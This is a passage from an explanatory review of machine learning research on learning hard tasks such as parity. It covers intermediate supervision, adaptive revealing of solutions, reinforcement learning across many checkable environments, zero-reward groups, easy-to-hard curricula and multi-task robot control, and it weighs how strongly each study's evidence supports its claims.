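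Standard deep networks, support vector machines, decision trees and boosting performed at chance level on the task. Gülçehre and Bengio then split a network into two parts. They trained the first to recognise which shape, if any, was in each block, and the second to answer the question from the first part's output. This network solved the task, while one with the same structure but no training on the shapes failed.

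Gülçehre and Bengio suggested that the problem was hard because it combines two very non-linear tasks, recognising shapes and comparing them. The comparison resembles a parity because knowing one shape gives no clue to the answer. In the 2016 journal version, however, they wrote only that the failure might indicate a difficulty with optimisation. Their caution was justified, because Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the same problem with 100% accuracy using a generic model. The hints had made up for a weakness of the networks and training methods of 2013, a much less lasting obstacle than the one in the parity theorem.

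### When solvers take different steps

The theorems assume that every training example breaks the task down in the same way, which is rarely true of real collections of worked solutions. MathInstruct, for example, combines 13 sets of mathematics solutions, some written as explanations and others as computer programs. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) asked whether correct solutions are still useful when they come from solvers who take different steps.

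They constructed tasks that are easy to learn from any one solver but, under cryptographic assumptions, impossible to learn efficiently from a mixture. Two solvers are enough if the choice of solver depends on the question. Suppose the first solver's steps are uninformative whenever the answer is 0, and the second's whenever the answer is 1. If every question comes with the uninformative solution, the steps tell the learner nothing beyond the answer, even though they are all correct and the learner knows which solver wrote each one.

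Learning can also fail when solvers are chosen at random and nobody records who wrote each solution, although the proof of this requires the number of solvers to grow slowly with the size of the task. Separating out any one solver's solutions makes the task easy to learn again. So does letting the learner request small batches of solutions to questions it still gets wrong, with each batch coming from a single solver.

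These are worst cases, and parity turns out to be much more forgiving. Joshi and colleagues considered solvers who add the relevant bits to a running result one at a time, in any order. For the eight-bit input above, two of the 24 possible orders give:

| Order of bits | Running result, starting from 0 | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 8, 5, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 3 |

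The running result changes whenever the solver adds a 1, so the number of changes equals the number of ones among the relevant bits, whatever order it adds them in. Over many examples, this number correlates with each relevant bit but not with the other bits, which reveals the subset.

Mixed orders still make learning slower. A simple algorithm based on these changes needs a number of examples proportional to $k \log d$ for a subset of $k$ bits, but only about $\log d$ with a single fixed order. Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in four-layer transformers trained from scratch on 100-bit inputs. The networks reached 100% accuracy with a fixed order and with a random order each time, even when 50 bits were relevant. The number of examples they needed hardly depended on the size of the subset with a fixed order, but grew almost in proportion to it with random orders.

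### Revealing part of a solution and then withdrawing it

In reinforcement learning, a model is especially likely to get no reward on tasks with long solutions. If a solution has 16 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 65,536 attempts. If it is given the first 15 steps, it succeeds half the time.

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, turned this into a training method called AdaBack. It shows the model the beginning of a worked solution and rewards the model for completing it correctly. When the average reward on a problem reaches a set threshold, the method reveals less of that problem's solution next time, and when the reward falls short, it reveals more. In effect, the model works through easier versions of each problem until it can solve the whole problem.

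AdaBack was tested on a chain of parities with Llama 3.2 1B, a pre-trained language model. For each of 16 input bits, the model writes a bit of its choice and then a check bit that must equal the parity of the input bit, the chosen bit and the previous check bit. A fully correct answer earns a reward of 1, and an answer that only has the right format earns 0.1.

A model fine-tuned on 1,024 full solutions and then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached a reward of only 0.1, so it had learned only the format. AdaBack, starting from the same kind of fine-tuning, learned the task in under 700 rounds of training. An earlier method that also reveals partial solutions, but doesn't adapt to the model's progress, reached only 0.8 after more than 16,000 rounds.

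The successful and failed models had all trained on complete solutions, so having the right steps in the data was not enough with so few examples. Amani and colleagues also report that AdaBack improved base models' results on three sets of mathematics problems. It did not help models that already had instruction tuning or whose pre-training had covered most types of problem. These models probably needed less help to find a first correct solution.

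### Whether steps and partner tasks help in the same way

Intermediate supervision works only if someone knows the right steps. For a hidden parity, anyone who can write down the partial results already knows which bits matter and could write a short program instead. The method is more useful when people can solve individual problems but can't write a program that solves them all, as with school mathematics. Wies and colleagues' parity proof uses about $d/2$ intermediate steps, and they leave open whether a small fixed number would bring a similar benefit.

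Kim and colleagues' partner tasks needed no such knowledge. Linear regression is not a step in computing a parity, yet it helped their transformer learn parity from examples in its input. Barak and colleagues' networks could learn a two-bit parity on ten-bit inputs within 100,000 updates because the same two bits mattered in every example, so the networks could store them in their parameters. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the two bits changed with every sequence, so the transformer had to learn a procedure for finding them. The hardness theorem can't explain why it failed to do so when trained on parity alone, since the theorem concerns a single hidden subset that stays fixed throughout training.

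The theorem implies that adding a regression task would not help a model learn a fixed parity of 32 bits out of 64. The gradient of the regression task doesn't depend on the hidden subset, so the signal about that subset stays as weak as before. Partial parities help because their labels depend on the subset. This is good evidence that the two mechanisms are different. Intermediate supervision supplies information that gradient descent can't extract from the answers, while the in-context partner tasks make a procedure easier to find.

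Training on intermediate steps can overlap with joint training on several tasks. In the permutation experiment by Both and colleagues, for example, the partner tasks were parts of the full task. Inferring a rule from examples is also a step in solving an in-context parity, so training on regression may teach that step even if no one has identified it. A developer who knows the steps of a hard task can train on them directly, while one who doesn't can only try partner tasks and measure whether they help.

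## Reinforcement learning on many checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning on a checkable task needs only a score for the final answer, which a program can compute, whereas intermediate supervision needs someone to supply the correct steps. Developers can therefore create hundreds of training tasks without writing solutions. This has let researchers vary the number of training tasks again, now with rewards instead of written answers, and look for tasks that a model learns only when it is trained on a mixture of tasks.

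### How a program sets problems and scores answers

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 checkable tasks, which they call verifiable environments. Each combines a text template, a program that generates random problems at a chosen difficulty, and a program that scores answers. In the sorting environment, the template contains an instruction to sort a list of numbers in ascending order, lists are longer at higher difficulties, and the scoring program compares the model's answer with the correctly sorted list.

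The scoring program can sometimes check an answer without solving the problem. To set an integration problem, the generator creates a function, differentiates it and shows the model only the derivative. The scoring program then differentiates the model's answer and checks that the two derivatives match. This is routine even though integrating an arbitrary function may be impossible in closed form. For a Sudoku, the program only has to check that the completed grid follows the rules.

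Scores can also give partial credit. When the task is to sort a list of $N$ numbers and $x$ of them are in the right place, the reward is $(x/N)^{10}$. With ten numbers, the reward is about 0.35 if nine are in the right place and about 0.001 if five are. An answer that the program can't read as a list gets a reward of −1.

### When every attempt fails

The most common training methods are group-relative. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training compares each one with the average of its group. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, use a simple version. If a group has $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

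$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j,$$

and the parameters move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $y_i$ the answer. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Here are the advantages for a group of eight, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

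| Correct answers | Average reward | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | None to score | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | None to score |

When one of eight answers succeeds, the gradient pushes the model strongly towards that answer. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and so is the gradient. The gradient is also zero if all eight succeed, but then the model has nothing left to learn from the problem.

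If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

The chance of a useful group is 99% when $p$ is one half, about 8% when $p$ is 1%, and one in 125,000 when $p$ is one in a million. A model that improves from one in a million to 1% is still very bad at the task, but it gets a useful group almost 10,000 times as often. A small improvement from training on other tasks could therefore determine whether training on a hard task succeeds.

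Many systems discard groups in which every answer has the same reward and generate new ones until the batch is full. The model can then learn something from every update, but it may have to generate many more answers to fill a batch. At a success rate of 1%, with eight answers per problem, it would attempt about 13 problems for each one it could learn from. Partial credit makes discarded groups less likely, since eight wrong answers to a sorting problem can still have different scores.

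### From 1 training environment to 256

To test transfer to new tasks, Zeng and colleagues randomly set aside 50 environments, with 50 problems from each. They then trained four models on sets of environments drawn from the other 350, with each set containing all the smaller ones.

| Environments in the set | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | The same, plus division, sorting and the Euclid game |
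| 16 | Twelve more, such as finding the shortest path through a network |
| 256 | Another 240 |

One of the models had 7 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. The other three had 1.5 billion and had already learned to write out their reasoning, two of them through reinforcement learning. For all four models, each larger training set gave better accuracy on the 50 held-out environments. Zeng and colleagues present these results as graphs without exact figures, so the gains are hard to compare with Tk-Instruct's roughly constant gain per doubling.

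The multiplication environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain why training on it alone did worst. A shortage of problems at the right level probably doesn't explain it either, because the difficulty adapts to the model. Each environment starts at its easiest level, adds a harder one whenever the model gets at least 90% of answers right at the current top level, and keeps only the four hardest levels reached so far. When the researchers instead fixed multiplication or sorting at the two easiest levels, the model soon got everything right and stopped learning.

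Difficulty is hard to adjust by hand for a large mixture of environments. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the top difficulty level was still 0, the easiest, in some environments and had risen as high as 12 in others. For all four models, adaptive difficulty gave better results on the held-out environments than a fixed range of 0 to 20.

Several of the held-out environments closely resemble environments in the largest training set. For example, SkyscraperPuzzle, CountdownClose and DoubleStackSorting were held out, while SkyscraperSumPuzzle, CountdownEqual and SingleStackSorting were in training. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of new tasks in familiar categories than to Super-NaturalInstructions, which holds out whole categories. Some of the gain between 16 and 256 environments may come from training on these similar environments.

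Another result shows transfer to less similar tasks. ProRL-1.5B-v2, one of the four models, had already been trained with reinforcement learning on 136,000 problems for more than 20,000 GPU hours, and its scores had levelled off. Training it for about 1,100 more GPU hours on all 400 environments raised its average on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points, whereas continuing with the original problems for 3,600 GPU hours instead raised it by only 0.49. The environments were not modelled on these benchmarks, so this is good evidence of transfer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having many tasks, because the two kinds of training also differed in their problems and in how they set the difficulty.

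### Gains that depend on the starting model

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *InternBootcamp*, using random sets of 8, 32, 128 and 512 tasks from a pool of 704. They used a language model to write most of the tasks' programs, then filtered out faulty ones. Each training step used 128 problems with eight answers to each. The more tasks a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on, the higher it scored on a benchmark of 118 reasoning tasks.

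This benchmark doesn't cleanly measure performance on new tasks. Li and colleagues removed training problems that also appeared in the test, but the tasks themselves could overlap. If all 118 test tasks were in the training pool, a random set of 512 tasks would contain about 86 of them, and a random set of 8 only one or two. Models trained on larger sets could then do better simply because they had trained on more of the test tasks.

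The run with 8 tasks also ended early, at step 300 of a possible 500. By then, nearly every group of answers was all correct or all incorrect, so the system could no longer fill its batches. The larger task sets kept supplying problems that the model could solve some of the time. This is an advantage of training on many tasks, but it doesn't require any transfer between them. RLVE's adaptive difficulty largely removes this advantage, so its comparison is the more informative of the two.

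Li and colleagues then trained models with 32 billion parameters on more than 1,000 tasks and tested them on the same 118 tasks and on nine outside benchmarks of logic, knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Model and training | 118 reasoning tasks | Nine outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| With reinforcement learning | 46.9 | 43.0 |
| With fine-tuning on written solutions | 61.1 | 53.2 |
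| With fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.5 | 52.5 |
| With reinforcement learning | 55.7 | 56.9 |

Reinforcement learning alone nearly doubled the first model's score on the 118 tasks but raised its average on outside tasks by less than a point. R1-Distill, which had already learned from a stronger model to write long chains of reasoning, gained 4.4 points on the outside tasks. A likely explanation is that many tasks use long reasoning, so practising it on puzzles also helps with mathematics or programming. A model without this skill may learn methods more specific to each puzzle.

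The gain of 8.6 points from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning fits this explanation, but nearly half of it comes from GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge. Fine-tuning had lowered the score on that test from 44.7 to 26.2, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 60.7. This suggests that part of the gain came from undoing damage caused by fine-tuning.

### Variety against quantity

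Training tasks can also differ in the tools they require. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use tools such as web search, stock-price lookups and gene databases. Their system runs the tools first and then writes a question that the results can answer, so each question has a known answer.

The paper's main comparison of variety and quantity uses supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. One series kept the number of examples at 12,000 and widened the range of tools from finance alone to finance, medicine, biology and academic research. The other used only web search and browsing, and increased the examples from 12,000 to 48,000. The table gives average scores, calculated from the paper's results, on four tests of general web research and six that involve finance, medicine, software or a wide range of apps.

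| Training data | Tools | General research | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 finance examples | 174 | 19.6 | 23.5 |
| 12,000 examples from four fields | 373 | 31.6 | 28.8 |
| 12,000 web-research examples | 2 | 27.9 | 17.3 |
| 48,000 web-research examples | 2 | 30.5 | 17.4 |

Training on more web-research data improved results slightly on web research and not at all on the other tests. The varied set did slightly better even on web research, with a quarter as much data. It led by more on the other tests, partly because it included financial and medical tools and several of those tests are about finance or medicine.

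The larger dataset may also have had less effect than its size suggests. Every run lasted 300 steps with a reported batch size of 64, for a total of 19,200 examples. Unless the system packed several examples into each place in the batch, the model trained on less than half of the 48,000 examples. The experiment shows that varied data is better for the same amount of training, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of four times as much training on narrow data.

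Chen and colleagues followed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using only problems the model had solved one to five times in eight attempts. They report that reinforcement learning adds more when the data is more varied. The average gain was 4.6 points with data from one field and 5.6 with all four, but only 3.5 with two. The number of problems also grew with the number of fields, from 800 to 3,200, so the larger gain with four fields may come from having more problems rather than more variety.

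A smaller experiment found almost no effect of task count. In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. (This is not the Li who led InternBootcamp.) The reward depends on solution quality, so a route twice as long as the reference route earns half as much for quality. They tested the model on five benchmarks of logic, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following.

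| Optimisation tasks in training | Average on five outside benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4 |
| 3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 52.9 |
| 7 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 53.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the variety of tasks improves generalisation more than the amount of data does, because the ten-task model did best with less data per task. But three tasks already gave most of the improvement, and in a separate experiment a model trained only on the route problem reached 52.9. Going from three tasks to ten added 0.6 points, which is less than the effect of changing the order of the problems. With all ten tasks, training on easy problems before hard ones gave 53.6, compared with 52.6 without that ordering. These results are good evidence that practice on optimisation problems transfers to other tasks, but very weak evidence that ten kinds of practice are better than three.

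The type of training made a much larger difference. Fine-tuning the same model on written solutions to the ten tasks lowered its outside average to 38.4. This matches *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, where supervised training on one task harmed the others and reinforcement learning helped them. Fine-tuning on solutions doesn't always lower the outside average. In InternBootcamp it raised the average, though the training data covered more than 1,000 tasks and also included 11,000 mathematics examples.

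Well-made environments may also matter more than a large number of them. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 85 environments with 842 tools and reports better results than rival systems that often have five times as many environments. The systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the effect of task count, but it shows that the number of environments alone poorly predicts how well training will work.

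### Three tasks that improved only in a mixture

Adding a task to the training mixture can also both help and hurt a task already in it. When Forge added mathematics problems to its ten optimisation tasks, the share of valid meeting schedules fell from 85% to 72%, but the average quality score for scheduling rose from 43.5 to 57.0, even with invalid schedules counted as zero.

InternBootcamp reports that a 7-billion-parameter model made no progress on three tasks when it trained on each of them alone, but improved substantially on all three after about 300 steps of training on 512 tasks that included them. Li and colleagues call this an "emergent moment". The three tasks are Hyperbaton (adjective order), PropositionalLogicFormalization (translating statements into logic) and Wordscapes (a word puzzle).

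The paper doesn't report how much compute the single-task runs used, apart from a general limit of 500 steps. A run on one of these tasks may also have been unable to take normal training steps, because the system can't fill a batch if almost every group fails and it discards those groups. A flat learning curve could then mean that the model received hardly any updates, rather than that it trained at length and learned nothing.

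Even with equal numbers of steps, the single-task runs would get far more practice on the task. If the mixture splits 128 problems per step equally among 512 tasks, each task gets one problem every four steps, or 75 in 300 steps. A single-task run of the same length would use 38,400. A task on which most groups fail would get even fewer than 75, because the system discards those groups. So little practice is unlikely to explain a large improvement, which suggests that much of the improvement came from training on the other tasks.

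This argument assumes that the system sampled the tasks equally, and the paper shows only three of the 512 tasks in the mixture. With so many learning curves to choose from, a few might show a sudden rise partly by chance. A better test would be to train the model without these three tasks. If it still improved on them, the other tasks must be responsible. If it didn't, training on the few problems from each task was necessary, perhaps because it let the model learn from its first successes.

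### One easier version that helped and two that didn't

Prakash and Buvanesh ran an experiment close to such a test. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on star-shaped networks, in which several branches lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of connections and must give the path from the centre to a particular endpoint. The hard version has ten branches and a path of ten points. The model never found a correct path, so it learned nothing from ordinary group-relative training.

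Three methods meant to help with rare rewards also failed. Two of them score each step of an answer by having a model complete the answer several times from before and after that step. A step earns credit if it raises the success rate, so no step earns credit when every completion fails. The third method trains the model to succeed at least once in several attempts, and it became unstable when almost all attempts failed. All three worked on a version with three branches and paths of three points, where the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training.

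Prakash and Buvanesh then left the basic training method unchanged and mixed easier versions of the problem with the hard one, in equal proportions.

| Easier problems mixed with the hard ones | Did the model learn the hard version? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Five branches, paths of five points | Yes |
| Two branches, paths of five points | No |
| Five branches, paths of two points | No |
| All three easier versions | Yes |

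In the two failed mixtures, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Its written reasoning suggests that, with only two branches, it learned to explore two and then commit to an answer, which is not enough when there are ten. With paths of two points, it seems to have learned to look up a single connection in the list, so it never had to follow a branch to the end, turn back and try another. The version with five branches and five points required a longer search and turning back, and the same procedure works on the hard version.

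The explanation for the two-branch version is probably incomplete. A model that explores two of ten branches at random should still find the right one about a fifth of the time, which would be plenty for group-relative training. So the model must also have made mistakes when following the longer branches.

Much of the success on the hard problems was transfer from easier ones. A model trained only on the version with five branches and five points solved about 65% of the hard problems without having trained on any of them. Training on an equal mixture of that version and the hard problems raised this to about 85%, so practice on the hard problems can explain only the remaining 20 points or so. Transfer came first and made the hard problems' own rewards available, since a model with a 65% success rate would fail all five attempts in a group less than 1% of the time.

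The study covers one small model and one kind of problem, and all four versions need the same type of answer, so it is better evidence for starting with easier problems than for combining different tasks. RLVE applies the same idea within each environment through its difficulty levels, and AdaBack makes a problem easier by revealing part of its solution. The InternBootcamp result would be more surprising if it held up, because a word puzzle and a logic exercise have no obvious procedure in common with most of the other 511 tasks.

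RLVE's held-out environments give the strongest evidence that training on some tasks improves performance on others. The models received no reward on those environments, so an easier path to a first reward can't explain the improvement. However, the experiment measures average accuracy and doesn't show whether any environment went from impossible to solvable. Together with the calculation for groups of eight, it suggests how a varied mixture could make a hard task learnable. Transfer would only have to raise the success rate to around 1%, and the model could then learn from the task's own rewards.

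### Learning without waiting for a reward

In robot control, tasks can help each other even when nothing earns a reward. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot on many movement tasks at once in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*. Their system, EZ-M, learns a model of how the robot's body responds to each action and uses it to plan. In a system that learns only which action to take, tasks can interfere with each other because they may require different actions in the same position. But the physics is the same in every task, so experience from one task can improve EZ-M's predictions for all of them.

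Liu and colleagues report that EZ-M learned more efficiently as the number of tasks grew, while systems without a shared model of physics got worse or stopped improving. On a set of difficult humanoid tasks, EZ-M matched or exceeded strong competing systems with at most one million steps of interaction, in three runs with different random seeds. EZ-M has other features designed for joint training, such as balanced sampling of tasks, so the shared model may not explain all of its advantage.

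The part of EZ-M that predicts movement can learn from every action, because the simulator always shows what happened next. By contrast, a language model trained only by comparing rewards within a group of answers learns nothing from a task until its answers earn different scores.
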